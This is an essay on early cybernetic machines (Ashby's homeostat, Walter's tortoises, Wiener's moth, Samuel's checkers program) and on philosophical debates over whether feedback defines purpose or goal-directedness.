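The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how a brain could be a machine and still learn. His standard example was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may spit at the fire, dab at it or walk almost into it, but later it settles where it is neither too hot nor too cold. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby asked what kind of mechanism would change its behaviour like this, usually for the better, without outside correction. According to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, Ashby published the core of his answer in 1940, three years before Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's paper, and built the homeostat in 1947 to demonstrate it.

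Ordinary negative feedback works only if somebody has connected the parts the right way round. Ashby gave the example of an automatic pilot that keeps an aeroplane level. If a mechanic connects it to the ailerons in reverse, it makes every roll worse and keeps doing so.

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's position. The unit converts this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position. The current flows through coils in the other three units and pushes their magnets, so every magnet moves all the others. The direction and strength of each connection can be set. With some combinations of settings, the magnets resist being pushed and return to the centre afterwards, while with others a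 small push sends them further and further from it.

Ashby could choose the settings by hand or leave them to a stepping switch in each unit. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four switches together gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. He took the values for the positions from a printed table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch began stepping. The switch stopped when the magnet came back.

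In one run Ashby joined three units in a ring. Write + for a connection that pushes the next magnet the same way as the last one moved, and − for one that pushes it the opposite way. The ring started as

(+)(+)(−) = −

so a push on the first magnet came back round as a push in the opposite direction, and the magnets settled. Ashby then reversed the middle connection by hand:

(+)(−)(−) = +

Now the push came back in the same direction, and the magnets ran away until a switch began to step. It controlled only the first connection, so it could not undo what Ashby had done. It stopped at a position that reversed the first connection too:

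(−)(−)(−) = −

and the ring was stable again. (A minus sign is necessary for this but not always sufficient, since a ring with very strong connections can still hunt.)

Ashby also tested the homeostat with complications he had thought of only after finishing it. He tied two of its magnets together with a glass fibre so that they could only move as one. The homeostat became unstable, stepped to new settings and settled. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place. This is good evidence that he had not built in the solutions beforehand.

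Ashby called such a system ultrastable. A stable system returns to its equilibrium after a disturbance. An ultrastable system also changes its own connections when they fail to bring it back, until it reaches a set that does. The homeostat changes its connections when a magnet passes the limit and otherwise keeps them. No part of it compares sets of connections or works out which would be best. He compared this process to natural selection.

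Ashby thought the limit corresponds to the point at which an animal must start trying something new to keep its essential variables within bounds. Essential variables are the quantities, such as body temperature, that must stay within certain bounds for an organism to survive. (In 1952 he used the term only for organisms and called the magnets' positions "main variables", though Asaro and others also apply "essential variables" to machines.) The trigger must lie between the normal state and death, because the animal has to act before an essential variable reaches its fatal value.

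His favourite case was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached in a tube. When the zoologist Herbert Jennings sent a stream of carmine grains at one, it did nothing at first, then bent aside, then briefly reversed the current of water that carried food to its mouth, then shrank into its tube. If the grains were still coming when it emerged, it shrank back at once. After ten or fifteen minutes of this, it broke loose and swam away.

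Ashby argued that organisms must be ultrastable, not just that they resemble ultrastable systems. If an animal regularly does one thing and later, in the same circumstances, regularly does another, something in it must have changed and stayed changed. That is hard to deny, but to conclude that the animal is ultrastable, he also had to assume that animals adapt by a kind of trial and error in which each trial differs from the last but has no special relation to it. *Stentor* doesn't fit this very well, because its reactions usually come in the same order, and the most drastic one, abandoning its tube, comes last.

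The homeostat also had no memory of its successes, so it would do worse than a rat that had learned both versions of a maze. When Ashby reversed a connection, let the machine settle and then restored the connection, the switch went through three unstable positions and stopped at the fourth, instead of returning to the position that had worked originally.

Blind search also becomes hopeless in a large system. Suppose each new setting has an even chance of suiting any one part, and all the parts must be right in the same trial. The search then takes 2ⁿ trials on average for n parts, which is 16 for four parts and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. If each part could keep a setting that suited it while the others went on changing, a hundred parts would need only about eight rounds. Ashby acknowledged a problem of this kind. He wrote that ultrastability is inadequate in systems without "part-functions"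 (variables that stay constant some of the time), and he devoted later chapters to systems that have them. A constant variable passes on no disturbance, so different parts can settle separately. Ashby's boast that a designer need specify only about six things to make a thousand-variable system stable, instead of at least a thousand, is therefore about the designer's labour and not the time the machine would take.

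Ashby chose the state that the homeostat preserved, but not the settings at which it came to rest. He adjusted each circuit to give no output when the magnet was at the centre, and he set the relay to close at about 45 degrees. Wiener greatly admired the idea and described the homeostat as a purposeless mechanism that seeks its own purpose by learning. It would be more accurate to say that it seeks its own means, since the search could end only with the magnets inside Ashby's limits.

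In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, McCulloch and Pitts sorted feedback devices into three kinds. Homeostatic devices keep something inside themselves constant. In servo devices, someone outside the circuit can change the target value. In appetitive devices, the circuit runs through the outside world. They admitted that these distinctions were somewhat arbitrary. A household thermostat is both a servo device and an appetitive one. None of the three definitions depends on who originally set the target value.

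### Walter's tortoises

W. Grey Walter studied the electrical rhythms of the brain at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. He thought that a brain's abilities might depend less on how many cells it has than on how richly they are connected. To find out how much two cells could do, he built small wheeled robots at home with the help of his wife Vivian. He called them tortoises, and in December 1949 he showed the first pair, Elmer and Elsie, to the press.

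Walter published so little about the design that his readers could hardly have worked out how the tortoises produced each kind of behaviour. That is the judgement of Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, which reconstructs the machines from photographs, circuit diagrams and unpublished notes in the institute's archives. A tortoise had three wheels. The front one did both the driving and the steering, and a photocell turned with it, so the cell always faced the way the wheel was pointing. Two valves amplified the cell's signal and worked two relays, which controlled the motors. The shell hung on a rubber mount and closed a contact when anything pushed it. Boden, in *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises*, gives the rules that resulted:

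| Light on the photocell | Driving motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | half speed | full speed |
| Moderate | full speed | off |
| Strong | full speed | half speed |

In the dark, the wheel kept turning and the tortoise looped across the floor. When the cell detected a light, the steering stopped at whatever angle it had reached, so the tortoise usually set off a little to one side. The cell then lost the light, the steering started again, and the cell picked up the light from a better angle. Close to a bright lamp, the steering came back on and the tortoise veered away. If the tortoise hit something, the contact connected the second valve back to the first, turning the amplifier into an oscillator that flipped the relays about once a second. The tortoise then butted, turned and recoiled until it was free, and could not respond to light during that time. McCulloch and Pitts had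 said that an animal with several feedback circuits needs a way for one to override another, because swallowing and inhaling at once would be disastrous.

Walter described what happened when light, low obstacles lay between a tortoise and a lamp. The tortoise knocked them aside as it wandered towards the lamp and away again, and sometimes it seemed to have arranged them neatly against the wall. No part of its circuit has anything to do with tidiness, though someone who saw only the result might well suppose that it liked a tidy room. This is probably the example that best supports Walter's argument, because he could explain all of the behaviour from the parts.

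Some of his other examples are weaker. He said that a tortoise seeks the best level of light instead of the most light, and he had a long-exposure photograph in which a candle on Elsie's back traced her path as she circled a lamp at a distance. Holland points out that she could have made the same track by repeatedly losing and finding the light, without avoiding bright light at all. In that case, Elsie was seeking the most light and failing to reach it. To tell which she was doing, an observer has to change the lamp's brightness and see whether her distance from it changes too.

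Walter also claimed that a tortoise placed between two equal lamps showed free will, "in the sense of unpredictability". It did not get stuck halfway between them, because its rotating photocell always detected one lamp before the other. In his notes he concluded, more carefully and correctly, that the ability to choose between equal attractions requires no mysterious power. He conceded in the same passage that the mechanism was deterministic, which many people would consider incompatible with free will.

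Walter designed the tortoises to recharge themselves in a hutch fitted with a 20-watt lamp and a charger. As a tortoise's batteries ran down, its valves amplified less, so a lamp that had been bright enough to repel it no longer did. A charged tortoise would avoid the hutch, one with low batteries would drive in, and once it had recharged, the lamp would repel it again and it would leave. Holland found photographs of Elsie entering the hutch but no record that the full cycle ever worked completely, although Asaro and Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* both describe it as something the tortoises did. Walter wrote that most tortoises, left alone, would run out of power on the way. The lamp eventually set fire to the hutch, and the replacement hutch had no charger. A BBC newsreel from about 1950, part of which runs at double speed, shows Elsie heading straight for the hutch,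 but Holland concludes that somebody had almost certainly disabled her steering for the shot.

Walter's boldest claim was about how his tortoises behaved in front of a mirror. Each tortoise had a small headlamp that he had added to show when the steering motor was running. When the cell detected the lamp's reflection in the mirror, the steering stopped and the lamp went out. The reflection then disappeared, so the steering restarted and the lamp came on again. Walter admitted that this had surprised him and that he should have predicted it. In a 1953 passage reprinted in *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, he described the tortoise "flickering, twittering, and jigging like a clumsy Narcissus". He added that in an animal such behaviour "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness".

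The tortoises may not have done this well. In the photograph Walter used to illustrate it, Elsie is carrying a candle, which is much brighter than her headlamp and does not go out when she detects its light. Holland thinks she was probably approaching the candle's reflection, bumping into the mirror and backing off. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* also reports that someone remarked, during a visit to Bristol in 2009, that modern replicas could not satisfactorily reproduce the behaviour. This evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent with Holland's reading.

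Even if the headlamp flickered exactly as Walter described, it is much more reasonable to conclude that flickering at a mirror is poor evidence of self-awareness in anything than that the tortoise is slightly self-aware. The circuit fully explains the flicker, and nothing in it distinguishes the tortoise's own lamp from any other.

Many scientists dismissed the tortoises as toys. Boden blames the vulgar publicity, which put off even some of Walter's colleagues, and Walter's failure to write at length about what the machines meant. Light-following novelties also already existed, such as a robot dog at a Paris radio exhibition in 1929 that followed a torch and barked when it came too close. Asaro still calls the tortoises theoretically trivial. Boden and Holland disagree, because Walter got varied behaviour from a few simple reflexes, some of which could override others, and roboticists returned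 to that method in the 1980s. Both views have merit. The circuit is simple, but its simplicity makes it a counterexample to the belief that such behaviour must have a complicated cause.

The tortoise's reference values were the levels of light at which its relays switched. Walter fixed them when he chose the components, but they shifted on their own as the battery ran down. If the recharging had worked reliably, this shift would have helped keep the tortoise running. Of all these machines, the tortoise therefore came closest to having a goal that changed with its own condition. But this depended on Walter, who noticed what a weakening amplifier would do and put the charger behind the lamp.

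### The moth and the bedbug

Wiener also had a light-following machine, but he wanted it to malfunction in order to demonstrate the theory of tremor he had developed with Rosenblueth and Bigelow. He and Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked Henry Singleton to build it. The machine was a three-wheeled cart with two forward-facing photocells, one for the left and one for the right. The amplified difference between their signals moved a tiller that steered the front wheel. Wiener called the cart the moth when it was connected so that it turned towards the brighter side and drove at the light, and the bedbug when it was connected so that it drove away.

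When Singleton's team turned up the amplification, the moth swung further and further from side to side as it moved towards the light, as in purpose tremor. A separate feedback loop held the tiller in position. When the amplification in that loop was too high, the tiller shook if there was no light to steer by. Wiener compared this shaking to the tremor of Parkinson's disease. In his account, steering towards a light opposes the second loop and weakens its feedback, which reduces the shaking. He thought a patient's tremor eases during voluntary movement for the same reason.

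The cart shows that excessive feedback in two loops can produce both patterns of shaking. It could not show that patients shake for the same reason, because its designers had built it to behave as their theory required. Cao and colleagues measured low feedback gain in patients, which suggests that excessive feedback may not be the cause of their shaking. The US Army Medical Corps photographed the cart alongside real cases of tremor to help train neurologists.

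The cart also shows that a description of a machine's goal has to include the direction of correction as well as the reference value. The moth and the bedbug have the same reference value, a difference of zero between the two photocells. The difference is zero both when the cart faces the light and when it faces directly away. Reversing the connection changes which of these headings the cart returns to after a nudge. The person who connected the wires decided both the reference value and the direction of correction.

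### Samuel's checkers program

The tortoises could not learn, but Walter built a separate circuit, CORA, that could. Boden explains that a tortoise with CORA attached would learn to respond to a whistle as it already did to light, by approaching, if someone repeatedly blew the whistle just before a flash of light. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that changed its own behaviour much more extensively by playing the game.

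Wiener explained how it worked in *God and Golem, Inc.* For each legal move, the program calculates a figure of merit from such things as how many squares the player commands, how freely the pieces can move and how many pieces each side has. It then makes the move with the highest figure. Suppose the weights for command, mobility and pieces are 9, 4 and 4, and that one move scores 3, 1 and 0 on these counts while another scores 2, 2 and 2. The totals are

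9×3 + 4×1 + 4×0 = 31

9×2 + 4×2 + 4×2 = 34

so the program makes the second move. A player with fixed weights like these has what Wiener called a rigid chess personality, and a trick that beats it once will beat it every time.

Samuel's program could also change the weights. After a game or a series of games, it went back over its record and gave more credit to the features that had occurred mainly in games it won, and less to those that had occurred mainly in games it lost. If the weights became 10, 3 and 2, the totals would be

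10×3 + 3×1 + 2×0 = 33

10×2 + 3×2 + 2×2 = 30

and the program would now make the first move. This is a more efficient search than the homeostat's, because the results of past games guide the next change instead of merely triggering it.

Wiener considered the objection that the designer had built all this intelligence into the machine. He agreed in one sense, but replied that Samuel had not foreseen every habit the program would form, or he would have beaten it easily. After a day or so of practice, the program beat him fairly consistently for a long time. Samuel said he was no expert, and he began to win again after more instruction and practice.

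The defeats are weaker evidence of learning than Wiener thought, because a program with fixed weights could also beat its author by calculating faster and making fewer slips. The program's need for a day's practice first is stronger evidence. Wiener was right that a designer can fail to foresee what a machine will do, but this applies to its moves and its weights. The program judged both by the standard of winning under the rules of checkers, and no number of games could change that standard. Samuel insisted in 1960 that such a machine has no intentions beyond those that people give it.

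Wiener thought that learning requires a fixed standard. He contrasted checkers with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules, so winning means nothing and nobody can learn to win. That standard did not have to be winning, however. If Samuel had swapped the labels on won and lost games, his checkers program would have re-weighted the same features by the same method and become steadily better at losing.

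## Counterexamples to the feedback definition

Anyone with the code of Samuel's program can find the standard it used to evaluate its games. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote their 1943 definition of purpose for observers who see only behaviour. Philosophers soon found behaviour that fits the definition but seems to have no purpose, and purposeful behaviour that does not fit it.

### Taylor's objections

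Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, started the dispute in the journal *Philosophy of Science* with *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He objected to most of the 1943 paper's definitions, though he called it highly original and thought it deserved scrutiny because Wiener's *Cybernetics* had since found so many readers.

Taylor noted that under the 1943 definition of behaviour, a perfectly still object would be behaving whenever the things around it moved, as a milestone would when cars drove past. He was right about the wording, but the objection is minor because a milestone supplies no energy, so its behaviour is not active.

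Taylor's objection to the definition of a goal is more serious, because it challenges the assumption that a behaviour's final condition reveals its goal. Since the 1943 paper doesn't define "correlation", Taylor took it to mean any mutual relationship. Everything that stops has such a relationship to something, so an observer could pick any end state as the goal, even that of a forest fire that stops at a river. Taylor suspected that people avoid absurd choices only by tacitly bringing in human purposes.

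Taylor also objected that the goal in firing a torpedo is to destroy the ship, not the ship itself. That is true of the people who fire it, but no part of the torpedo registers whether the ship sinks, so the objection fails once the navy's goal is separated from the torpedo's. The 1943 paper was still wrong about the torpedo's goal. If the torpedo steers to keep the ship dead ahead, and a faster ship sails straight away from it, the torpedo falls further and further behind while its steering error stays at zero. In the feedback sense, its goal is therefore to hold a bearing, not to hit the ship.

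### The compass and the car

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same volume, without Bigelow. They remarked that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper, and they complained that he had not said what he meant by purpose.

Rosenblueth and Wiener's best answer to his worry about end states was a test, which Tugby describes in *Teleology*, a philosophical survey of the subject. An observer who suspects that a thing has a certain goal can put it in different situations and see whether it changes its behaviour so that it still reaches the goal. The forest fire does badly on this test, because if the wind shifts, it burns in another direction and goes out somewhere else. They accepted that purposefulness then comes in degrees, since some things can cope with many more changes than others.

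They also denied that a machine's goal must be the one its designer intended. They pointed out that a complex weapon might end up persistently killing unintended targets. For example, a torpedo that steers towards the loudest engine could turn round and chase the ship that fired it. This is a good argument that a machine's goal in the feedback sense can differ from its extrinsic purpose, but it does not show that the machine has a goal in Taylor's sense.

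In their reply, they also conceded that passive behaviour can be purposeful. Tugby notes that their examples of simple goal-directed things included a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. A compass needle swings back to north after a nudge, but it has no power supply of its own. If swinging back is enough for purpose, many other things that settle down after a disturbance must have purposes too.

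*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes an example in which a car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". The example was used to ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. It might make no difference to the man, who has to predict the car's path.

The example assumes, however, that the car's purpose is clear, and Taylor had asked how anyone could establish that. A driver who only wants to frighten the man may follow him in the same way and brake at the last moment. A driver who wants to kill him might also abandon the chase on recognising him as his brother. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept both points, since braking and abandoning the chase are behaviour, but an observer who has watched only the chase cannot tell whether the driver wants to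 kill the man or only to frighten him.

### Desire and belief

In a rejoinder, Taylor admitted that Rosenblueth and Wiener were right to rebuke him for not saying what he meant by purpose. He then defined behaviour as purposeful when an agent desires something that has not yet happened, believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about, and behaves that way because of the desire and the belief. He took the idea from a 1926 article by the philosopher C. J. Ducasse. He also observed that Perry had reviewed almost the same thesis as Rosenblueth and Wiener's more than thirty years earlier. Taylor's account is close to the provisional definition Perry began with, that in purposive action the agent's expectation helps to determine what the agent does.

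This account easily explains the cases that are difficult for the feedback definition. A knight can search for the Holy Grail even if there is no Grail, because he desires it. The driver who wants to murder the man and the one who wants to frighten him have different desires, even if their cars have moved in the same way so far.

Taylor's definition treats desire and belief as already understood, and he used "belief" very broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, Taylor was willing to say that the man had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. If belief is that broad, it is hard to see why a torpedo does not tacitly believe that turning left will bring the ship dead ahead. Taylor needed to identify some further feature of desire or belief that torpedoes lack.

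He made a better point in passing, which is that people infer other people's purposes from their behavior but usually know their own without watching themselves. A method that looks only at inputs and outputs cannot account for this difference. An engineer might reply that a torpedo could radio its settings back to the ship without first observing its own course. The parallel is fair up to a point, but it relies on what is inside the torpedo, which the method leaves out.

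### Goals that do not exist

The Holy Grail is a counterexample to the 1943 claim by Rosenblueth and colleagues that reaching a goal requires signals from the goal at some time, because something that does not exist cannot send signals. In 1959, the American philosopher Israel Scheffler developed this into a general problem about missing goal-objects.

The best repair, which von Glasersfeld took from Powers, puts the goal inside the system as its reference value. Tugby traces a version of this to Frederick Adams, who argued in 1979 that a feedback system works from a representation of its target rather than from signals the target sends. In a thermostat, the dial's position could represent the target temperature even if the room never reaches it.

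A simple calculating machine shows that the repair works even when the goal is impossible. Suppose the machine looks for a fraction p/q whose square is exactly 2. It starts with p and q both at 1 and compares p² with 2q². If p² is too small, it adds 1 to p. If p² is too large, it adds 1 to q. If the two are equal, it stops. The fractions run

1/1, 2/1, 2/2, 3/2, 3/3, 4/3, 5/3, 5/4, …

and eventually close in on 1.414…, but the machine never stops, because no fraction has a square of exactly 2. The error controls every step although the fraction it is looking for does not exist.

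A second machine could be built without the instruction to stop. Only the first machine contains a condition that would end its search, but that condition never arises, so both machines print the same fractions for ever and an observer could tell them apart only by opening the case. The internal reference value therefore answers Scheffler's difficulty, but anyone who adopts it has to give up the purely behaviouristic method.

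Some critics object that a thermostat is too simple to represent anything, except figuratively. Defenders of the revised definition don't need the word "represent", because the thermostat's feedback requires only that the dial physically set the temperature at which the heating shuts off.

It is harder to say what goal the setting gives the machine. Suppose a heat-seeking missile chases a decoy flare. Tugby thinks it still seems correct to say that the missile's goal was to destroy the aircraft. But if its setting only keeps the hottest spot dead ahead, the missile has done what the setting requires, and the person who fired it has failed. A greyhound that chases a mechanical hare seems different, since people naturally say that it has made a mistake. One reason may be that the greyhound can bite the hare and discover that it is not food, while the missile cannot discover anything about the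 flare. A reference value alone does not enable a machine to be wrong about what it is pursuing.

In *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, Falk (1981) tried to add to the feedback definition with a theory of natural signs. He defended the use of negative feedback to explain purpose against Taylor, and argued that evolution explains how naturally adapted feedback systems arise. He conceded that some dissatisfaction remains, because chance plays a part in any evolutionary explanation. His approach may help with the greyhound, whose ancestors lived by catching real animals, but a missile has no such ancestry.

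### Would it still get there?

Scheffler also raised a difficulty about multiple goals. A cat waiting at a mousehole might go to a bowl of cream if somebody put one down, so its waiting alone does not show that it is after a mouse. An experimenter could fill in the hole and see whether the cat leaves. This is Rosenblueth and Wiener's test again, and it takes as evidence of a goal what the cat would do if circumstances changed, rather than what it does now.

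The philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), Richard Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961) worked out this idea in detail. Simon (1976), in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, groups them among those who tried to replace terms such as "purpose" with non-teleological ones. Their main concepts were plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the same goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts when something gets in the way.

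Nagel's favourite example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks, the extra water would push the figure above 90 per cent if nothing else changed. Nagel called such a change a primary variation. The system is goal-directed because the kidneys and muscles then work at different rates, which brings the figure back. The wider the range of primary variations the system can handle, the more goal-directed it is.

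Requiring that a system be able to reach its goal by different routes deals well with Taylor's complaint that any end state can pass for a goal. The requirement is hard to apply to failures, since a system that never reaches its goal may never show this ability. Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who cried at night while his parents were asleep. Nobody came, so we can't tell from the outcome whether the baby wanted milk, play or a cuddle. The natural repair is to ask which of these would have stopped the crying. Nagel himself sometimes used this hypothetical form, saying that the kidneys would have acted differently if the blood had contained more water.

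Hypothetical tests can also give the wrong answer. Scheffler imagined a dog that cannot get out of a cave and paws at the door. Presumably, a dog that wants to leave would go out if the door opened. But if it is freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold and decide to stay, which would wrongly suggest that it had never wanted to leave. One could add that the dog would go out provided its goal did not change, but that would make the definition of a goal circular.

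For a thermostat, the internal reference value removes this circularity. The proviso becomes "provided nobody turns the dial", and the position of a dial is an ordinary physical fact. The wiring makes the hypothetical statements true. Tugby suspects that only the dog's goals or intentions could make such statements true of the dog, and he suggests that the world may contain irreducibly goal-directed powers. Machines do not support that suggestion. But nobody can yet identify an equivalent of the dial in the dog, so the objection remains open in that case.

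### Two heaters

All these tests check whether a system reaches a goal despite changes, but they do not establish that it does so by feedback. Wimsatt's complaint that both sides had relied on an intuitive notion of feedback applies here. This puts in doubt the premise that an observer can detect feedback from inputs and outputs alone.

The heater in the earlier example, with its dial at 20 and a gain of 9, keeps the room at 18 degrees when it is 0 outside and at 17 when it is −10. A second heater can match this without any thermometer in the room. It measures the outdoor temperature O and supplies

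0.9 × (20 − O)

units of heat an hour, which comes to 18 units on the milder day and 27 on the colder one. Since each unit keeps the room one degree warmer than the outdoors, the room again settles at 18 and 17 degrees. The second heater uses no feedback, because nothing that happens in the room affects it. Yet anyone who recorded only the weather and the settled temperature of the room would find the two heaters identical.

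The two rooms reach different temperatures if someone lights a stove in each that gives off 5 units an hour. On the milder day, the room with the feedback heater warms by half a degree, to 18.5, while the other warms by five degrees, to 23. An observer can therefore detect feedback from outside the device by introducing a disturbance that the rival device cannot measure. But a more elaborate rival could also measure the stove's output, and the observer would then need another test.

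What counts as an input also depends on where the observer draws the boundary. If the system is the whole house, the indoor thermometer is hidden inside it. If the system is only the heater, the thermometer reading is an input, and anyone can change it by holding the bulb in a warm hand. The feedback heater will then shut off even as the room grows cold. This is a much better test, but the observer has to know where the thermometer is. The objection refutes the idea that one can always recognise feedback from a record of behaviour, but it does not refute an account of purpose as feedback.

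### The marble in the bowl

A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back, overshoots a little and settles at the bottom. It does this from any direction, even if a finger knocks it off course on the way. Its behaviour is therefore plastic and persistent, but hardly anybody would say the marble has a goal. Pendulums raise the same problem, and Taylor had already used one as an example in 1950.

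The likeness between marbles and servomechanisms goes deeper than this description suggests. Near the bottom of the bowl, the force on the marble is roughly proportional to its distance x from the centre, and friction opposes its velocity v. With m for the marble's mass and a for its acceleration,

m a = −k x − c v

where k depends on the weight of the marble and the shape of the bowl, and c on the friction. A motor that returns a lever to a set position, pushing in proportion to the error and damping the movement, obeys the same equation. If the numbers match, the marble and the lever trace the same curve on their way back. A steady push F also leaves both of them off centre by F/k, just as the heater leaves the room short of 20 degrees. One could exclude the marble by requiring a goal-directed system to come all the way back, but that would exclude Watt's governor too.

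In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. One response is to accept that the marble is slightly goal-directed. Rosenblueth and Wiener would probably have agreed, since they accepted the compass. Nagel would not, because almost everything that returns to equilibrium would then qualify and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that the definition would assign the wrong goal to a faulty regulator. If a thermostat's thermometer reads five degrees low, the thermostat persistently keeps the room near 25 with its dial at 20. Defining the goal by the internal reference value answers this objection, since the dial is still set to 20.

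Another response is that the marble has a goal only if somebody cares where it settles. The phrase "may be interpreted" in the 1943 paper suggests this reading, which resembles what the philosopher Daniel Dennett later called the intentional stance. Bedau replies that undiscovered forms of life have goals that nobody cares about, and that caring where a marble settles does not give it a goal.

### Adding more pendulums

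Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring that the parts of a goal-directed system be independent, meaning that no law of nature ties the state of one to the state of another. A Watt governor and its engine meet this condition because, when they are disconnected, the engine can run at any speed regardless of how far the governor's arms spread. The forces that displace the marble and bring it back are not independent in this way, since the laws of motion fix both.

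Bedau finds this condition ambiguous. He considers several ways to make it precise, together with a related proposal about complexity, and gives a counterexample to each.

| Added requirement | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | A pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it |
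| The restoring forces also work together | The kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood separately |
| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent | Any working regulator, since its corrections match the disturbances |
| They would be independent without the system's own structure | A marble in a bowl, since smashing the bowl ends the balance |
| The link between disturbance and restoration is not simple and direct | A pendulum with a balloon, a distant waterfall and bridge traffic affecting it |

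The proposed requirement wrongly excludes the kidneys, the muscles and working regulators in general, all of which are goal-directed. It also wrongly admits the other counterexamples, which are systems without goals.

Bedau's examples are effective against complexity as a criterion, but none of the six requirements is negative feedback. He says in a note that accounts based on internal structure face analogous difficulties, but does not work through one there. Even his most elaborate pendulum has no part that detects the bob's position and adjusts the magnet in response. With such a part, the pendulum would be a servomechanism, and it would be much less obvious that it had no goal.

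A more exact definition would require the deviation to control a separate supply of energy. This would exclude the compass needle and the marble, which rolls back on the energy that the push gave it. Watt's governor meets the requirement because the engine's speed controls the supply of steam. The requirement also handles the soaring vulture better than the 1943 rule does, because the muscles with which the vulture steers run on energy from its food.

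The sun is a harder case. If its core began to burn hydrogen faster, the core would heat up and expand, the expansion would cool it, and the burning would slow. A deviation therefore controls the release of energy from an enormous store, but few people would say that the sun has a goal. Nagel's idea about independent parts helps exclude the sun, which has nothing like a governor that could be disconnected while leaving the rest intact. A system with a separable sensor that controls its own supply of energy is close to what most people want "goal-directed" to cover. But this definition is no longer behaviouristic, and philosophers may have adjusted it until it fit the right examples. It also leaves open why adding a sensor should give a thing a goal.

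### Value

Bedau thinks the feedback definition leaves out value. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and people benefit from an engine that runs at a steady speed, but nobody need benefit when a marble comes to rest in a bowl. He tests this by adding a beneficiary. An animal's organ of balance might be something like a marble in a bowl, or a person might put a marble in a bowl on a table to see whether the table is steady. In both cases the marble moves as it did before, but now it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. He argues that being part of a larger system is not enough, since a complicated solar system could contain a part that behaves like the marble and still have no goal.

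These examples show that value matters to function, but having a function is not quite the same as having a goal. As Tugby points out, a coat peg has a function when people use it in pursuing their goals, but is far too simple to pursue a goal itself. The marble on the table is like the peg. It helps the person who wants to know whether the table is steady.

Bedau regards value as necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness, and he allows this condition to be met when an appropriate person merely believed or intended that a system would be of value. On this view, a thermostat still running in an abandoned house, where it benefits nobody, has a goal only because of what somebody once intended. Oddly, an identical thermostat that had come together by accident would have no goal, even though it would respond to cold in the same way. Perry, who thought it incidental that people had designed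 the thermostat, would have put both in the same class.

One can identify systems that correct their own errors by describing a sensor, a setting and a power supply, so Bedau has not shown that identifying them requires mentioning value. He has a better case against the claim that error correction gives a system a purpose of its own. An engineer can state a thermostat's goal precisely without saying to whom its failure would matter. Nahas raises the related objection that a goal must belong to an agent.

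Bedau holds that something can be good for a thing only if that thing has interests that do not depend on what anyone else values. He says water is good for a plant in this sense but not for the vortex in a draining bath, although the vortex also lasts only as long as water flows into it. He admits that explaining this difference would require a theory of value, which he does not offer.

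## The objection that only living things have needs

Bedau lacked a theory to explain why water is good for a plant but not for a vortex. The philosopher Hans Jonas had offered one in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953). He argued that living things have needs because they must keep renewing themselves to exist, and that torpedoes and thermostats have no needs. Jonas, a German-born student of Martin Heidegger, probably first heard of cybernetics in Canada, from the systems theorist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. His essay makes several arguments against Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, some stronger than others.

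### Death as the goal of life

Jonas objected to the 1943 definition of a goal as a final condition. Every animal stops moving for good when it dies, so if a goal is simply the condition in which motion ends, death is the goal of life. This result is more awkward than Taylor's forest fire because death is what animals work hardest to avoid.

Jonas's argument succeeds against the 1943 definition. Even requiring a "definite correlation" with another object does not exclude death, since a carcass lies in a definite relation to the ground. But Rosenblueth and Wiener had begun to repair the definition before Jonas criticized it, and the test they proposed in 1950 easily excludes death. If a farmer fences off a cliff, the sheep do not look for another way to die, but if he fences off their pasture, they look for a gap.

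### The pilot and the automatic pilot

Jonas also asked where in a torpedo its purpose could be. The receptor that picks up the sound of a ship has no goal, since it would respond to the same sound if it sat on a workbench. The rudder and the wiring have no goal either. If the torpedo has a goal, it must belong to the whole, meaning the parts and their organisation.

A whole can have a property that none of its parts has. A thermometer and a furnace, once connected, can keep a room warm in changing weather, though neither can do so alone. Jonas had to show that purpose is not such a property, and he tried to do so by comparing a torpedo with a vessel under human control.

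Suppose a man steers a ship by watching a compass and turning the wheel. We would ordinarily say that the purpose is his, not that he and the ship have become one purposive being. If an automatic pilot takes over, then according to Jonas, the cyberneticist must say that the purpose belongs to the ship and its equipment as a whole. But the ship had no purpose while the man was steering, and it would be odd if it acquired one when he left.

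Common sense is weak support for Jonas's argument. People formed it before they had seen machines that steer, and Wiener had already set it aside when he treated a bomber and its pilot as a single servomechanism. Even if we trust it, the argument shows only that the hull did not gain a purpose, which is less than Jonas wanted. If the purpose was in the man steering rather than in the ship, the natural place to look for it after an automatic pilot replaces him is in the automatic pilot.

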